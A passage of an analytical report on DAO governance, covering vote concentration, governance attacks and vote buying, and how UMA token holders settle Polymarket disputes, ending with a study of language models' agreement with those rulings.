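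Messias and Ide's figures only partly support their claim that delegation amplifies the inequality of token ownership. The Gini coefficient of token holdings was already above 0.99 in four of the five DAOs, so it could hardly increase. In Compound, the number of accounts needed for a majority fell from 19 for tokens to 13 for delegated votes. In Uniswap, that number seems to have risen, since eight or fewer accounts held half the tokens. Some of the largest token accounts may belong to treasuries or exchanges that never vote, so the comparison is rough. Inequality increased most clearly in Nouns, a DAO that auctions digital art, where the coefficient was 0.75 for tokens and more than 0.94 for voting power.

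The websites where people choose delegates may help concentrate votes. Tally, the main one, can list delegates in order of voting power, so newcomers see the most powerful ones first. If some newcomers simply pick a name near the top, the leaders gain more power whether or not they vote well. Messias and Ide didn't vary the order of the list, so they can't tell how much the order matters. Tally could find out by showing half its visitors a random order and comparing their choices with everyone else's. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026), a study of 48 DAOs, also connects the concentration of votes to the design of the voting system.

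### When trust replaces checking

A good reputation can also make a delegate more dangerous. *Delegated Control, Agency Conflicts and Governance Cycles in Token-Based Platforms* (Fabi, Laturnus and Rossello, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how this could happen. New delegates are unknown, so they work hard to earn trust. As their reputation improves, the people who lent them votes sensibly spend less time checking on them. Misconduct then becomes more profitable because fewer people are likely to notice. Eventually some delegates abuse their position, the DAO suffers a failure, and new, unknown delegates replace them, which restarts the cycle.

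Suppose a delegate could make $100,000 by secretly voting in a company's interest but would lose $300,000 in future pay if caught. If holders check often enough to have a 50% chance of catching the delegate, the expected loss is $150,000, which is more than the gain. If they grow more trusting and the chance falls to 20%, the expected loss is only $60,000. A trusted delegate may also have more future pay to lose, which strengthens the incentive to stay honest. But with a 20% chance of being caught, that pay would have to exceed $500,000 to outweigh the gain.

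MakerDAO's holders rewarded correct votes on average, but that doesn't settle whether the model is right, because the model predicts how checking changes as a particular delegate becomes more trusted. A researcher could test this by comparing how strongly holders react to equally bad votes by a newcomer and an established delegate.

Fabi and colleagues find that a platform is more stable if delegates build reputation slowly and get paid in tokens. Building reputation slowly keeps people checking for longer, but also makes good newcomers wait longer for influence. Token pay gives delegates a stake of their own, which fits Fan and colleagues' finding that delegates who owned more of MakerDAO's token voted correctly more often.

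### Decay, caps, renewals and new grants

Davó and colleagues recommend that reputation fade over time, so that people who leave don't keep their power forever. They didn't test this, and its effect depends on who hands out new reputation. If every score falls by 10%, everyone's share of the votes stays the same until some members receive new points and others don't.

Suppose a founder has 900 points and stops contributing, while the other members together start with 100 and earn 20 a month. They need 40 months to catch up with the founder if scores don't fade, and about 21 if every score fades by 5% a month.

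Decay instead concentrates reputation if a majority controls the grants. In the earlier example, a faction with 51 of 100 points awards itself 10 more each month and has about 75% of the votes after ten months. If all scores also fade by 10% a month, its share reaches about 83%, because its opponents lose points and gain none. Decay is therefore safer when new points come from settled questions or outside assessors than when members vote on them.

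A cap limits the share of votes one person can have. *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?* (2025) proposes both caps and decay for networks of AI agents, but says that researchers still need to find out whether they would work. A cap has to be low to make much difference. With a 5% cap, 11 people can still form a majority, fewer than the 16 it took in dxDAO. To guarantee that a majority takes at least 62 people, the number it took in Genesis Alpha, the cap would have to be about 0.8%.

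People can also get around a cap with a Sybil attack, in which one person uses several accounts. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) argues that these attacks defeat rules meant to limit large token holders. Reputation is harder to split because members can't move existing points to another account, but they can earn new points under a second name. A cap therefore needs identity checks too.

Time limits are another way to keep old trust from turning into permanent power. In MakerDAO, each delegate's contract expired after a year, and a delegate who wanted to continue had to attract votes again under a new one. This makes token holders reconsider a choice they might otherwise forget. A ban on returning would also force out good delegates, and delegates in their last months would have less to lose by misbehaving. Fan and colleagues did not compare this system with one without expiry, so there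 is no estimate of how much expiry helps.

MakerDAO also tried to attract smaller delegates through its pay. Delegates who disclosed their identity could earn up to $12,000 a month, depending partly on the square root of the number of tokens people had entrusted to them. Someone with 2,500 tokens could earn half the maximum, and someone with 10,000 or more could earn all of it. Four delegates with 2,500 tokens each could therefore earn $24,000 between them, twice as much as one delegate with 10,000. This made it easier for small delegates to afford the work, but it didn't limit how many votes a popular delegate could collect.

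New grants can spread voting power more directly. Voting became less concentrated after the token giveaways that Han and colleagues studied, but recipients may not be interested in voting. In a 60-day trial on DAOstack in 2019, Kyber Network, a trading service, gave preset votes to nearly 5,000 people. It would have taken 711 of them to form a majority, far more than in any other DAO on the platform. Only about 1% ever voted, and 27% of the proposals passed.

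## Can control of a vote be bought?

Since tokens are for sale and few holders vote, someone who wants a particular decision can work out whether buying it would pay.

### When a purchase pays

Suppose an attacker buys *n* tokens at an average price of *p*, votes, and later sells them at a price of *p′*. Let *G* be the attacker's private gain from the decision, and *C* the cost of getting the votes apart from the tokens themselves, such as trading fees. The attack pays if:

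*G* > *C* + *n*(*p* − *p′*)

The last part is the loss on resale, which can't exceed what the attacker paid for the tokens and is zero if the price doesn't fall. If the attack might fail, the attacker has to multiply *G* by the chance of success.

As in Goldin's registries, low turnout makes *n* smaller. Suppose a network has 100 million tokens worth $1 each, and holders of 10% of them vote. An attacker could outvote them by buying just over $10 million of tokens from people who don't vote. Just over $5 million would be enough if the regular voters were willing to sell, because each purchase would also take a vote from the other side. If everyone voted, control would cost just over $50 million.

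If the price then falls to 60 cents, the attacker who spent $10 million loses about $4 million on the tokens, but still profits if the decision is worth more than that loss plus fees. Stealing the treasury would probably make the price fall at least that far. A favorable safety verdict on one AI model might barely change the price, and the attacker could then sell the tokens for about what they cost.

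The example assumes that the attacker can buy every token at the market price. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs, Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) examined how realistic this was for 26 DAOs. On average, only 5% of a DAO's tokens were used in recent votes. But the Uniswap exchange had enough tokens available to match the usual number of votes in just two DAOs, and a large purchase pushes the price up. The Uniswap figures understate the supply because they leave out exchanges run by companies, such as Binance.

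Most of the 26 DAOs count a token only if its holder has delegated its votes, to someone else or to themselves, before voting opens. An attacker can therefore buy more tokens than other people have delegated and make a proposal before anyone can respond. In six DAOs, at least one account already held that many. One of the six was Hifi Finance. EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* reports that an attacker won control of it in a last-minute vote in October 2026 and that about $1 million in collateral moved.

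The profit from buying control of a vote also depends on what the treasury holds. In March 2024, the Ampleforth DAO's assets other than its own token were worth about five times as much as all its delegated tokens. In theory, an attacker could have bought as many tokens as were delegated, lost all the money spent on them, and still made a large profit by taking the treasury. Uniswap's treasury held only its own token, UNI, so stealing from it would have reduced the value of the stolen tokens.

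The mismatch is greatest when a nearly worthless token still controls other people's money. In August 2026 an attacker spent about $951 on voting tokens of Term Labs, an investment service, and drained roughly $8.5 million, according to Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M after attacker buys control* (2026). A month later, another attacker spent $20,200 on the token of Neutron, a blockchain already in maintenance mode, and won control of applications holding $9.5 million. The attacker moved $1.8 million out before the people running the network halted it, according to White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*. They also halted the connected Cosmos Hub, which stayed offline for more than 24 hours (Toon, *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack*, 2026).

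### Borrowing the votes

An attacker who borrows tokens doesn't lose money when the price falls, because the lender gets back the same number of tokens. The attacker pays interest and has to leave other assets with the lender as security. At 10% a year, borrowing $10 million worth of tokens for ten days costs about $27,000.

A flash loan requires no security because the borrower must repay it within the same blockchain transaction or the whole transaction is void. In April 2022 an attacker used a flash loan of about $1 billion to get two-thirds of the votes in Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency designed to hold a steady value. Beanstalk's emergency rule let a majority of that size carry out a proposal immediately. The attacker voted to take Beanstalk's assets, then repaid the loan. Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76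 million.

Nobody had time to stop the flash loan attack. Even a short delay between getting tokens and voting would have prevented it, because a flash loan must be repaid within a single transaction. A short delay doesn't stop someone who buys tokens or borrows them through an ordinary loan.

Buyers can also limit their losses by selling quickly. Many DAOs record each person's voting power when voting opens, so a buyer can vote and then sell. In November 2023 an attacker bought tokens in Indexed Finance, a portfolio service, and proposed to take over its remaining funds. The attacker voted and sold the tokens within ten hours of buying them. One of the founders appealed for help, and members narrowly defeated the proposal. A second attacker then bought more tokens than the first. Members could stop this attack only by passing a proposal that would have made the funds permanently inaccessible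 to everyone. Neither side wanted that, and the attacker withdrew in exchange for about $10,000.

### Twenty-eight attacks and incidents

Feichtinger and colleagues collected 28 attacks and other incidents from published reports and conversations with experts. Fourteen involved control of tokens and four involved bribery, while others relied on faulty code or misleading proposals. In *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) counted ten incidents from the same list in which attackers acquired tokens on the market to win a vote.

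Five of the ten attacks failed, and in each of those, someone trusted could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. Yuan Finance also had someone with a veto, but they didn't use it when an attacker bought 4% of the tokens and passed a malicious proposal.

Ten cases are too few to show how well vetoes work. Such a list also includes only the attempts that somebody noticed, and missing money is easy to notice. If a company quietly bought enough votes to win a favorable decision, the attack might never be reported.

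The July 2024 attack on Compound, a lending service, relied on purchases, loans and low turnout. The attackers moved about 560,000 of Compound's COMP tokens from exchanges into 29 accounts over four months, and borrowed another 118,000 from Compound itself. Their first two proposals failed. Fewer people voted against the third, probably because they expected it to fail too. It passed by fewer than 50,000 votes, with 82% of the votes in favor arriving in the last 34 minutes. The winning side used only about 7% of all COMP.

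The proposal would have moved 499,000 COMP, then worth about $24 million, from the treasury into an investment product run by the buyers' group. The tokens the group had bought were worth about $27 million at the same price. Even if the group could have kept everything it moved, it would have been worse off if the price fell by more than about 47%, because its own tokens and the 499,000 would both have lost value. The group withdrew the proposal within days in return for a plan to share Compound's income with token holders. Compound's voters later appointed a vetoer.

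Only four of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues examined had rules against such last-minute surges. Angle, Origin and Frax keep voting open for two more days if a proposal reaches the minimum turnout late, and Lido accepts only votes against a proposal on the last day. Fifteen DAOs had nobody who could stop a malicious proposal. Seven, including Uniswap and Gitcoin, shared all of Compound's weaknesses. Giving a small group a veto would help, but anyone who wanted to block a good proposal could then do so by winning over that group.

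### Who has votes in 48 large DAOs

*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, by the same researchers, examined token balances as of September 2025 in 48 active public DAOs on Ethereum, chosen for the size of their treasuries. In 39 of them, the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power.

Thirty-six of the DAOs required holders to register before voting, nearly always without proving who they were. On average, holders had registered only 21% of outstanding tokens, which exclude those in the treasury or not yet fully released to staff and investors. More than half of outstanding tokens were registered in four DAOs. If holders had registered 21% of the $100 million of tokens in the earlier example, an attacker could outvote them by buying and registering slightly more than $21 million worth, unless other holders registered in time.

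Exchanges and lending services hold many of the unregistered tokens on behalf of customers. In 14 DAOs, they held more tokens than voters had registered. An exchange could use those tokens to win a vote without buying any. In 2022 Binance registered its customers' Uniswap tokens, then reversed this after a public outcry and called it a mistake. Lido doesn't require registration, and the researchers say Binance holds enough Lido tokens to decide any vote. They recommend that exchanges pass the votes on to their customers.

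#### Locking up voters' tokens

Fifteen of the DAOs make people lock up their tokens to vote. An attacker then loses more on resale because they can't sell before others react to the decision. Six of them release tokens after a waiting period, typically one or two weeks, during which the tokens carry no votes. The other nine give more votes for longer locks. On Curve, a token exchange, a token locked for four years carries a full vote, and one with two years left carries half a vote.

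None of the 15 DAOs that locked voters' tokens had suffered a purchase attack, but known purchase attacks are rare enough that all 15 could have escaped by luck. Locking also can't cost attackers more than they paid for the tokens. The Neutron attacker staked the purchased tokens 12 minutes before voting closed, according to Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage following attacker stake* (2026). Even if the attacker could never have sold them, a loss of $20,200 would have been trivial compared with $9.5 million.

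#### How intermediaries undo the lock

Long locks also created demand for ways to avoid them. Curve, Angle, Balancer and Frax pay voters a share of their profits, and people who lock tokens for longer get more. Many holders want the money but don't want to give up the right to sell for up to four years. An intermediary such as Convex takes their tokens, locks them for the longest period and keeps renewing the lock. The intermediary keeps the votes and gives holders a substitute token that earns the profits, minus a fee. Holders can sell the substitute whenever they like, though often for much less than the original.

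| DAO | Longest lock | Intermediary | Share of the DAO's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 4 years | Convex | 53% |
| Angle | 4 years | StakeDAO | 57% |
| Balancer | 1 year | Aura | 65% |
| Frax | 4 years | Convex | 46% |

Convex, an intermediary, casts Curve votes on tokens whose losses from a bad decision would fall mainly on its customers, who have given up their votes. This weakens the case for locking tokens, which is that people who can't sell will vote carefully. Anyone who wants to control Curve can concentrate on Convex instead of persuading thousands of holders.

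Delegation also separated votes from ownership, though to a lesser degree. In about a fifth of the DAOs, the ten largest delegates' share of the voting power was over 5 percentage points higher than that of the ten largest direct voters, and in Gitcoin the difference was 19.5 points. In about 40% of the DAOs that allowed delegation, delegating made almost no difference. The 0x Protocol, the only DAO where delegation spread power more widely, lets holders divide their votes among several delegates.

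### Paying for votes without buying tokens

Curve's voters decide which of its trading pools receive new tokens as rewards, and outside projects pay them to favor particular pools. If 1% of the votes would bring a project $50,000 in rewards, it can profitably pay anything less than that for them. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) cites Votium as an active market for votes, where smart contracts can check that voters voted as the buyer wanted. Curve usually tolerates this trade, but its emergency committee cut off one project's rewards in 2021 after the project gained outsized influence.

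Other services have rented votes directly. At Paladin Lending, for example, holders put their tokens into a pool, and customers paid a fee to vote with those tokens. The customers never received the tokens, so they didn't have to post collateral and lost nothing if the price fell. By 2024 the pools were almost empty, and Feichtinger and colleagues concluded that nobody could have taken over a DAO using the pools alone.

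Small holders may sell their votes for very little. Suppose 10,000 people each hold 1,000 tokens worth $1 apiece, and a proposal would halve the price. Each would lose $500 if it passed. But if they think their votes have a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the result, selling them costs each holder an expected 50 cents. A buyer who offered each holder $1 could get all 10 million votes for $10,000, and the sellers would together lose $5 million if the proposal passed.

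Spreading votes widely can make bribery harder or easier. A briber has to reach more people, as *Voting-Bloc Entropy* points out, but each may charge less, and a smart contract can make the same offer to everyone. In a DAO where a few people hold most of the votes, the briber needs only those few, but they have more to lose if the token's price falls. Delegates can be the cheapest to bribe because they control many votes without owning the tokens. But most are publicly known, at least by a pseudonym, so they risk their reputation, future income and possibly prosecution.

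A briber may not need money in advance. In 2021, a proposal to take over Venus, another lending service, promised its supporters $29 million in tokens. The proposal won a majority, but the developers canceled it.

### What secret ballots can prevent

A vote buyer usually wants proof of how someone voted before paying. If nobody can find out how a person voted, that person can take the money and vote the other way, so buying votes makes little sense. Most DAOs publish each vote next to the voter's account, which gives the buyer that proof.

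Of the 48 DAOs, only Illuvium hid votes during voting. This keeps someone planning a last-minute surge from seeing how many votes it will take, but it also keeps members from noticing a hostile surge while they can still respond. As in Goldin's registries, the votes became public once voting closed, so a buyer can check them before paying.

Permanent secrecy would do more to discourage bribery, but it is harder to achieve when votes have different weights. In the earlier software example, immediate release received 55 votes. Even if every ballot is secret, anyone who knows the holdings can tell that A voted for it, because the other four voters have only 45 tokens between them. Publishing only the winner would hide more, but members could no longer check the count themselves.

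Secrecy also fails to prevent vote buying if people hand over control of their votes beforehand. In a scheme called a Dark DAO, voters deposit their tokens with a program that pays them and votes as the buyer wants. Other members can't detect the deal. Feichtinger and colleagues knew of no active Dark DAOs in 2024, but researchers had built prototypes. A polling booth makes this kind of deal difficult because each person has to go in alone, but people can vote online from anywhere.

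A secret ballot can't stop someone from buying tokens and voting with them, and it makes good judgment harder to reward. MakerDAO's token holders could move their votes toward delegates with better records only because they could see those records. If a network publishes members' accuracy scores and a member's score rises after the answer to a question turns out to be "yes", anyone can infer how that member voted. Updating scores only after every 20 questions would reveal less about each vote, but members would wait longer for their weights to reflect their records.

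### Votes that nobody can sell

Non-transferable reputation rules out the quickest attacks. Nobody can buy it on an exchange or get it through a flash loan, and earning it may take an attacker months of useful work. Pahari and colleagues cite non-transferable votes as one reason dxDAO could let anyone make a proposal without much danger.

People can still sell the whole account by giving someone else the secret key that controls it. The buyer risks the seller keeping a copy and using it to vote the other way. A program that controls the key for both of them could remove that risk. Feichtinger and colleagues describe Dark DAOs as a way to subvert identity credentials and buy token votes. A network could make selling accounts harder by checking each member's identity at every vote, but the verified member could still vote as a briber asked.

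An attacker who bribes reputation holders has no tokens to resell at a loss, so the bribes are the only cost in the attack condition. The size of a bribe depends mainly on how much influence and future pay the member would lose if caught, which is very little for a member about to leave. When reputation is concentrated, the attacker also has fewer people to bribe. In dxDAO, where 16 members held a majority and the treasury was once worth $81 million, an attacker could in theory have offered each of them $2 million and kept $49 million.

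The threat of prosecution would raise the price of a bribe if the members were known and the law clearly banned such payments. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* notes that buying votes in a DAO may well be legal.

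## What happens when voters have money on the answer?

Voters who stand to profit from one of the answers don't need a bribe to vote for it. Many of the people who settle disputes for the prediction market Polymarket are in that position. When its customers disagree about what happened, Polymarket relies on UMA, an oracle (a service that reports outside events to blockchain programs) whose voters stake a token of the same name. UMA is the largest live test of whether people with tokens at stake judge facts well. In April 2026, its voters settled 230 disputed contracts with more than $1 billion in trading, according to Bloomberg figures in Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes*.

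### From proposal to penalty

After an event, someone proposes an answer and puts down a bond. Anyone can challenge the answer by putting down a bond too, usually within two hours to two days. An unchallenged answer becomes final without a vote. After a first challenge, Polymarket's system normally asks for a new proposal, and UMA's token holders decide only if that proposal is also challenged. According to UMA's *FAQs*, whoever is wrong loses their bond, and a successful challenger receives half of the proposer's.

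Token holders have 24 hours to submit a scrambled vote and another 24 to reveal it. An answer wins if holders of at least 65% of all staked tokens choose it and voters use at least 5 million tokens in total. Otherwise the question goes to another round.

Under the rules in UMA's *DVM 2.0*, anyone who votes for a losing answer or doesn't vote forfeits 0.1% of their stake. Those who chose the winning answer divide the forfeited tokens in proportion to their stakes. As in Goldin's registries, the winners have only agreed with the majority, though UMA's documents call them "correct".

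### Why it pays to predict the majority

Suppose a voter has staked 10,000 UMA. *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026) gives a price of 51 cents per token in May 2026, which made that stake worth about $5,100. The voter loses 10 tokens by ending up in the minority. If the winning side has 80% of the staked tokens and the other side 20%, a voter with the same stake in the majority earns 2.5 tokens.

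Suppose a voter is 90% sure that the true answer is "yes" but thinks there is a 70% chance that the majority will vote "no". Voting "yes" loses 6.25 tokens on average, while voting "no" loses only 1.25. The voter's 90% confidence doesn't affect either figure. Peer prediction researchers try to avoid this kind of payment for agreement, and UMA's FAQs acknowledge that voters are "incentivized to vote with the majority".

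Paying for agreement works well when the truth is obvious. If millions of people watched a team win the Super Bowl, each voter expects the others to name that team, so the best way to match them is to tell the truth. UMA calls such an answer a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people can make the same choice without communicating. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) objects that many disputes, perhaps most, have no such point, because people would usually settle a case with an obvious answer to avoid the expense.

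The objection applies better to lawsuits than to most of UMA's work. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that more than half of the challenges they studied concerned answers proposed too early, such as a winner named before the game was over. Polymarket Guide's *Whitelist Address Standards* reports that over 80% of disputes end with a ruling of "too early". Voters can often settle these disputes by checking when the answer was proposed.

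The objection has more force in the remaining disputes, which include some of the largest. Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that a $345 million market on peace with Iran depended on whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent". In another market, people traded over $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit, and the voters decided that this was not a suit.

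Careful voting also takes time that UMA barely pays for. Devor counted 354 votes on Polymarket disputes in March 2026, more than 11 a day. UMA pays stakers about 17% a year in new tokens, which would be about $870 for the voter with 10,000 tokens. At March's pace, that is roughly 20 cents per dispute. But someone who ignored all 354 votes would have lost about 30% of their stake in a month under the 0.1% rule. Small holders therefore lose money if they stay away, but earn too little to investigate every case. The penalty solves the problem of low turnout that Goldin expected in token-curated registries, but it gives people who know nothing about a question a reason to copy someone else.

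Secret ballots are supposed to prevent copying, but voters argue about each case on Discord, a chat service, and can announce their votes there. One person told DL News in 2025 that the trick was to create "momentum when it matters", since arguments posted after the vote come too late. In chat logs that DL News saw, a token holder said prominent bettors often asked for votes that matched their bets.

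### Ukraine's minerals

In March 2025, people had traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. No qualifying agreement existed when someone proposed settling the question as "yes". Others challenged the proposal, and Polymarket published a clarification that it was too early to settle. UMA's voters still chose "yes".

Web3 Is Going Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* blames a large token holder for swaying the vote. CoinDesk's *Uma Protocol* identifies an account called BornTooLate.Eth, which had built up more than 1.3 million UMA. That is about a quarter of the minimum turnout UMA requires, so the account could not have won alone. Other voters must also have chosen "yes", perhaps because they expected it to win with such a large holder behind it. CoinDesk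 adds that nobody appeared to have made much money, so the motive is unclear.

Polymarket admitted that the result contradicted its own clarification but refused refunds, saying "this wasn't a market failure". Under UMA's rules, the voters who had voted against the false answer were counted as wrong and lost 0.1% of their stakes to the majority.

Even a near-unanimous vote can be wrong. In an earlier dispute, nearly all voters decided that Donald Trump's son Barron was probably not involved in a cryptocurrency called DJT, but Polymarket said the evidence that he was involved was conclusive.

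### A phone call and a bitcoin sale

A 2026 dispute shows how quickly voters can change sides. Polymarket's customers had traded about $12 million on whether President Trump would talk to China's president, Xi Jinping, in March. Two weeks into the war with Iran, reporters asked Trump whether he had spoken to Xi about it, and he said, "I have." Chinese state media, which often report such calls, never confirmed one.

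On the evening of 29 March, the price of "yes" rose to imply a 96.5% chance. Devor found no new report of a call that could explain the rise. A voter with roughly 10% of the votes had announced on Discord that they had voted "yes". Polymarket then stated that credible reports did not agree that the two men had spoken. Dozens of voters switched their votes, and the market resolved to "no".

"No" may well have been the right answer, and a statement from the company that runs the market is a good reason to reconsider what its rules mean. But voters can also use the statement to predict how others will vote, and the final count doesn't show how much each effect influenced the result. If voters generally follow Polymarket's statements, Polymarket is deciding the disputes and the token holders are ratifying its decisions. If they sometimes don't, as in the Ukraine case, bettors can't rely on those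 statements.

In another 2026 dispute, everyone agreed on the facts. People had traded more than $60 million on whether Strategy, a company known for hoarding bitcoin, would sell any by the end of May. On 1 June it disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoins, worth about $2.5 million, between 26 and 31 May. Two people in turn proposed "no" as the answer, and others challenged both proposals. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026) describes the argument just before the vote. People who had bet on "yes" said that the date of the sale determined the answer under the rules, while Polymarket told voters that confirmation after the deadline didn't count. One "yes" bettor had wagered $19,610 and stood to receive about $200,000.

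Versions of the same question with later deadlines had already resolved as "yes" without a dispute. "Yes" traded at 12 cents in the May version when it went to the token holders, so traders expected them to side with Polymarket even though the sale had taken place in May. Questions about AI models could cause the same problem. If testers break a model's safeguards on day 29 and publish their results on day 31, a forecast that they would succeed "within thirty days" is right or wrong depending on how someone reads the rules.

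### How many voters had placed bets

A UMA stake and a Polymarket bet both put a voter's money at risk. The tokens should gain value if people trust UMA's rulings, whichever answer those rulings support, but the bet pays only if one particular answer wins. Someone with both will vote accurately to protect their tokens only if they stand to lose more on the tokens than they could gain on the bet.

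For a large token holder, the penalty for a losing vote is small compared with what a bet can pay. Suppose a voter has 1 million staked tokens, worth $510,000, and a bet that will pay $50,000 if the answer is "yes". Voting "yes" against a "no" majority costs about $640, including the lost share of other voters' penalties, so the vote is worthwhile if it raises the chance of winning the bet by more than about 1.3 percentage points. If "yes" wins, the voter pays no penalty, even if that answer is false.

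UMA relies mainly on a different deterrent, the threat that the token's price would collapse after a corrupt ruling. Stakes stay locked for a week, so voters couldn't sell in time. In this example, the price would have to fall by nearly 10% to cancel out a $50,000 gain. Liu and colleagues point out that such a loss isn't tied to what a cheat could gain from a particular market, and that it doesn't compensate the people who lost their bets. All UMA tokens together were worth about $46 million in May 2026, after the price fell 98% from its 2021 peak.

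Because votes and bets are both on public blockchains, reporters could compare them. Three news organizations did so in 2026.

Bloomberg found that nine wallets had cast about half of all the UMA votes used to settle Polymarket disputes over three years. The nine could not have reached the 65% threshold alone, but by voting together they could have kept any other answer from reaching it. One person may own several of these wallets, and one wallet may vote for many people, so fewer or more than nine people could be in control.

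Wall Street Journal reporters used Polymarket and blockchain data to link at least 60% of active UMA voters directly to Polymarket accounts (*The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*, Osipovich and Kessler, 2026). *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarizes their other results. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the outcome, and in most disputes the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power. *Strange Judges* reports more than 300 disputes in which a voter had a stake, which implies that the reporters examined about 1,500.

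Devor, writing for Barron's, randomly sampled 50 markets that UMA votes had settled over four months and used an AI coding tool to search the blockchain records. In 36 of the markets, at least one voter had an active bet on the market, and in every case the vote matched the bet.

Chance can't explain the gap between one in five and 72%. If the 72% came from a random sample of 50, the true share would probably be between about 58% and 83%. The two newspapers may have counted different things, since Barron's counted markets that reached a vote, while the Journal's figure is for disputes, some of which may have ended earlier. They also covered different periods, and the overlap between voters and bettors may have grown. The result also depends on how much evidence a reporter requires to decide that two accounts belong to one person, and on whether a $5 bet counts as a stake. Both figures could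 be too low, because a voter can easily bet from an account that nobody has linked to them.

Honest voting can partly explain the perfect match between votes and bets. Someone who sincerely thinks the answer is "no" will tend to buy "no" shares and vote "no". Trading continues during the vote, so people can also bet after making up their minds. But some honest voters should have found that the evidence went against a bet they had made earlier. Unless they had all sold those bets, at least a few should have voted against them, and Devor found none who did.

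### What UMA and Polymarket replied

UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Devor that the conflicted votes "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". Anyone could check this by recounting the 36 votes without the conflicted voters. Lambur may be right about the count, since many of them may have held few tokens. But a recount would not measure their influence on others. In the Trump-Xi market, the price of "yes" approached 97 cents after a single voter's announcement.

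Polymarket replied that penalties give voters strong reasons not to contradict "a verifiable outcome", whatever bets they hold. That is plausible when the outcome is obvious, because a false vote would almost certainly lose, but much less so when either side could win. Polymarket also said that only 0.21% of its markets had led to a UMA vote in the previous 12 months. The figure is good evidence that token holders don't decide most bets, but it doesn't measure how well they judge the disputed ones. Disputed markets also tend to be large, with more than $4 million in trading on average in April.

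Some voters defend the conflict of interest. A group called UMA.rocks expelled a prominent member known as Scout over allegations of market manipulation. Scout admitted to regularly voting on markets while holding bets in them, and told the Journal that the alternatives were "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest". This is a blunter version of Goldin's argument about diligence, and it is partly right. Someone with $50,000 bet on a question will read the rules more closely than someone earning 20 cents, but the bettor will also look for whatever reading of the rules makes the bet pay.

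### A whitelist for proposers

UMA's main reform so far is a list of people who may propose answers. Its token holders approved the change that allowed it on 6 August 2025, according to The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025), the proposal they voted on, gave Polymarket control over who can propose answers to its questions, the size of the bonds and the time allowed for challenges. But anyone can still challenge an answer, and anyone who stakes UMA can still vote on a market they have bet on.

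The first list included Polymarket staff, staff of Risk Labs (which manages the list for UMA), and anyone who had made at least 20 proposals in three months with more than 95% accuracy. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that the requirement later fell to five proposals in six months with at least 95% accuracy. The list grew from 37 addresses in September 2025 to 177 in November.

This is a simple form of reputation weighting, in which people gain or lose the right to propose based on their record. In the first month, incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% compared with August. Some of that drop may reflect a different mix of questions. A large improvement is still plausible, because many disputes came from people who proposed answers too early, and Polymarket Guide's *The Proposer Whitelist* reports that 14% of proposals from people not on the first list were wrong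 before the change. The list helps much less with questions whose answers are unclear. Disputes rose again as Polymarket grew, and there were more between January and mid-May 2026 than in all of 2025.

The basic arrangement has survived the criticism. Vigna's *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of settling bets can be manipulated. Later that month, OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026) reviewed a new UMA contract for the second version of Polymarket's system. Disputes still go to a token vote under the new contract, but the audit also mentions a way for a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator to settle a market. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* reports that a market about old bitcoin wallets entered "final review" in December 2026 after two challenges.

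Polymarket's newer platform for US customers doesn't use UMA, and Kalshi, a rival company, decides all disputes itself. Polymarket also had a legal reason to choose token holders as judges in 2022. Chepkova writes that using outside judges helped the company argue that it was a decentralized service beyond the reach of US regulators. The choice is therefore weak evidence that Polymarket expected token holders to judge best.

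Liu and colleagues propose keeping the token vote but allowing appeals. Before each vote, the system would estimate how much someone could gain from a false answer, and would hold the vote only if controlling it required putting at least that much at risk. Anyone who thought the result was wrong could post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer. If the reviewer agreed, the voters who had backed the false answer would lose their stakes, and the money would compensate the people they had harmed. In the Ukraine case, by contrast, the penalty fell on the minority.

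In simulations based on past Polymarket disputes, 99% of the markets that attracted enough stake needed at most about $120 in voter rewards, under moderate assumptions about the cost of checking the evidence. The protection depends on an honest, competent reviewer, so the design brings back an appointed judge for the hardest cases.

### How often is UMA wrong?

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) compared UMA's rulings with the answers of five AI language models on 259 disputed Polymarket questions that later reached a final answer. The researchers asked the models to search the web for evidence from before the ruling and apply Polymarket's rules. Each model answered each question three times, and the researchers took its majority answer.

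| Model | Agreement with the final ruling |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o with built-in search | 71.4% |

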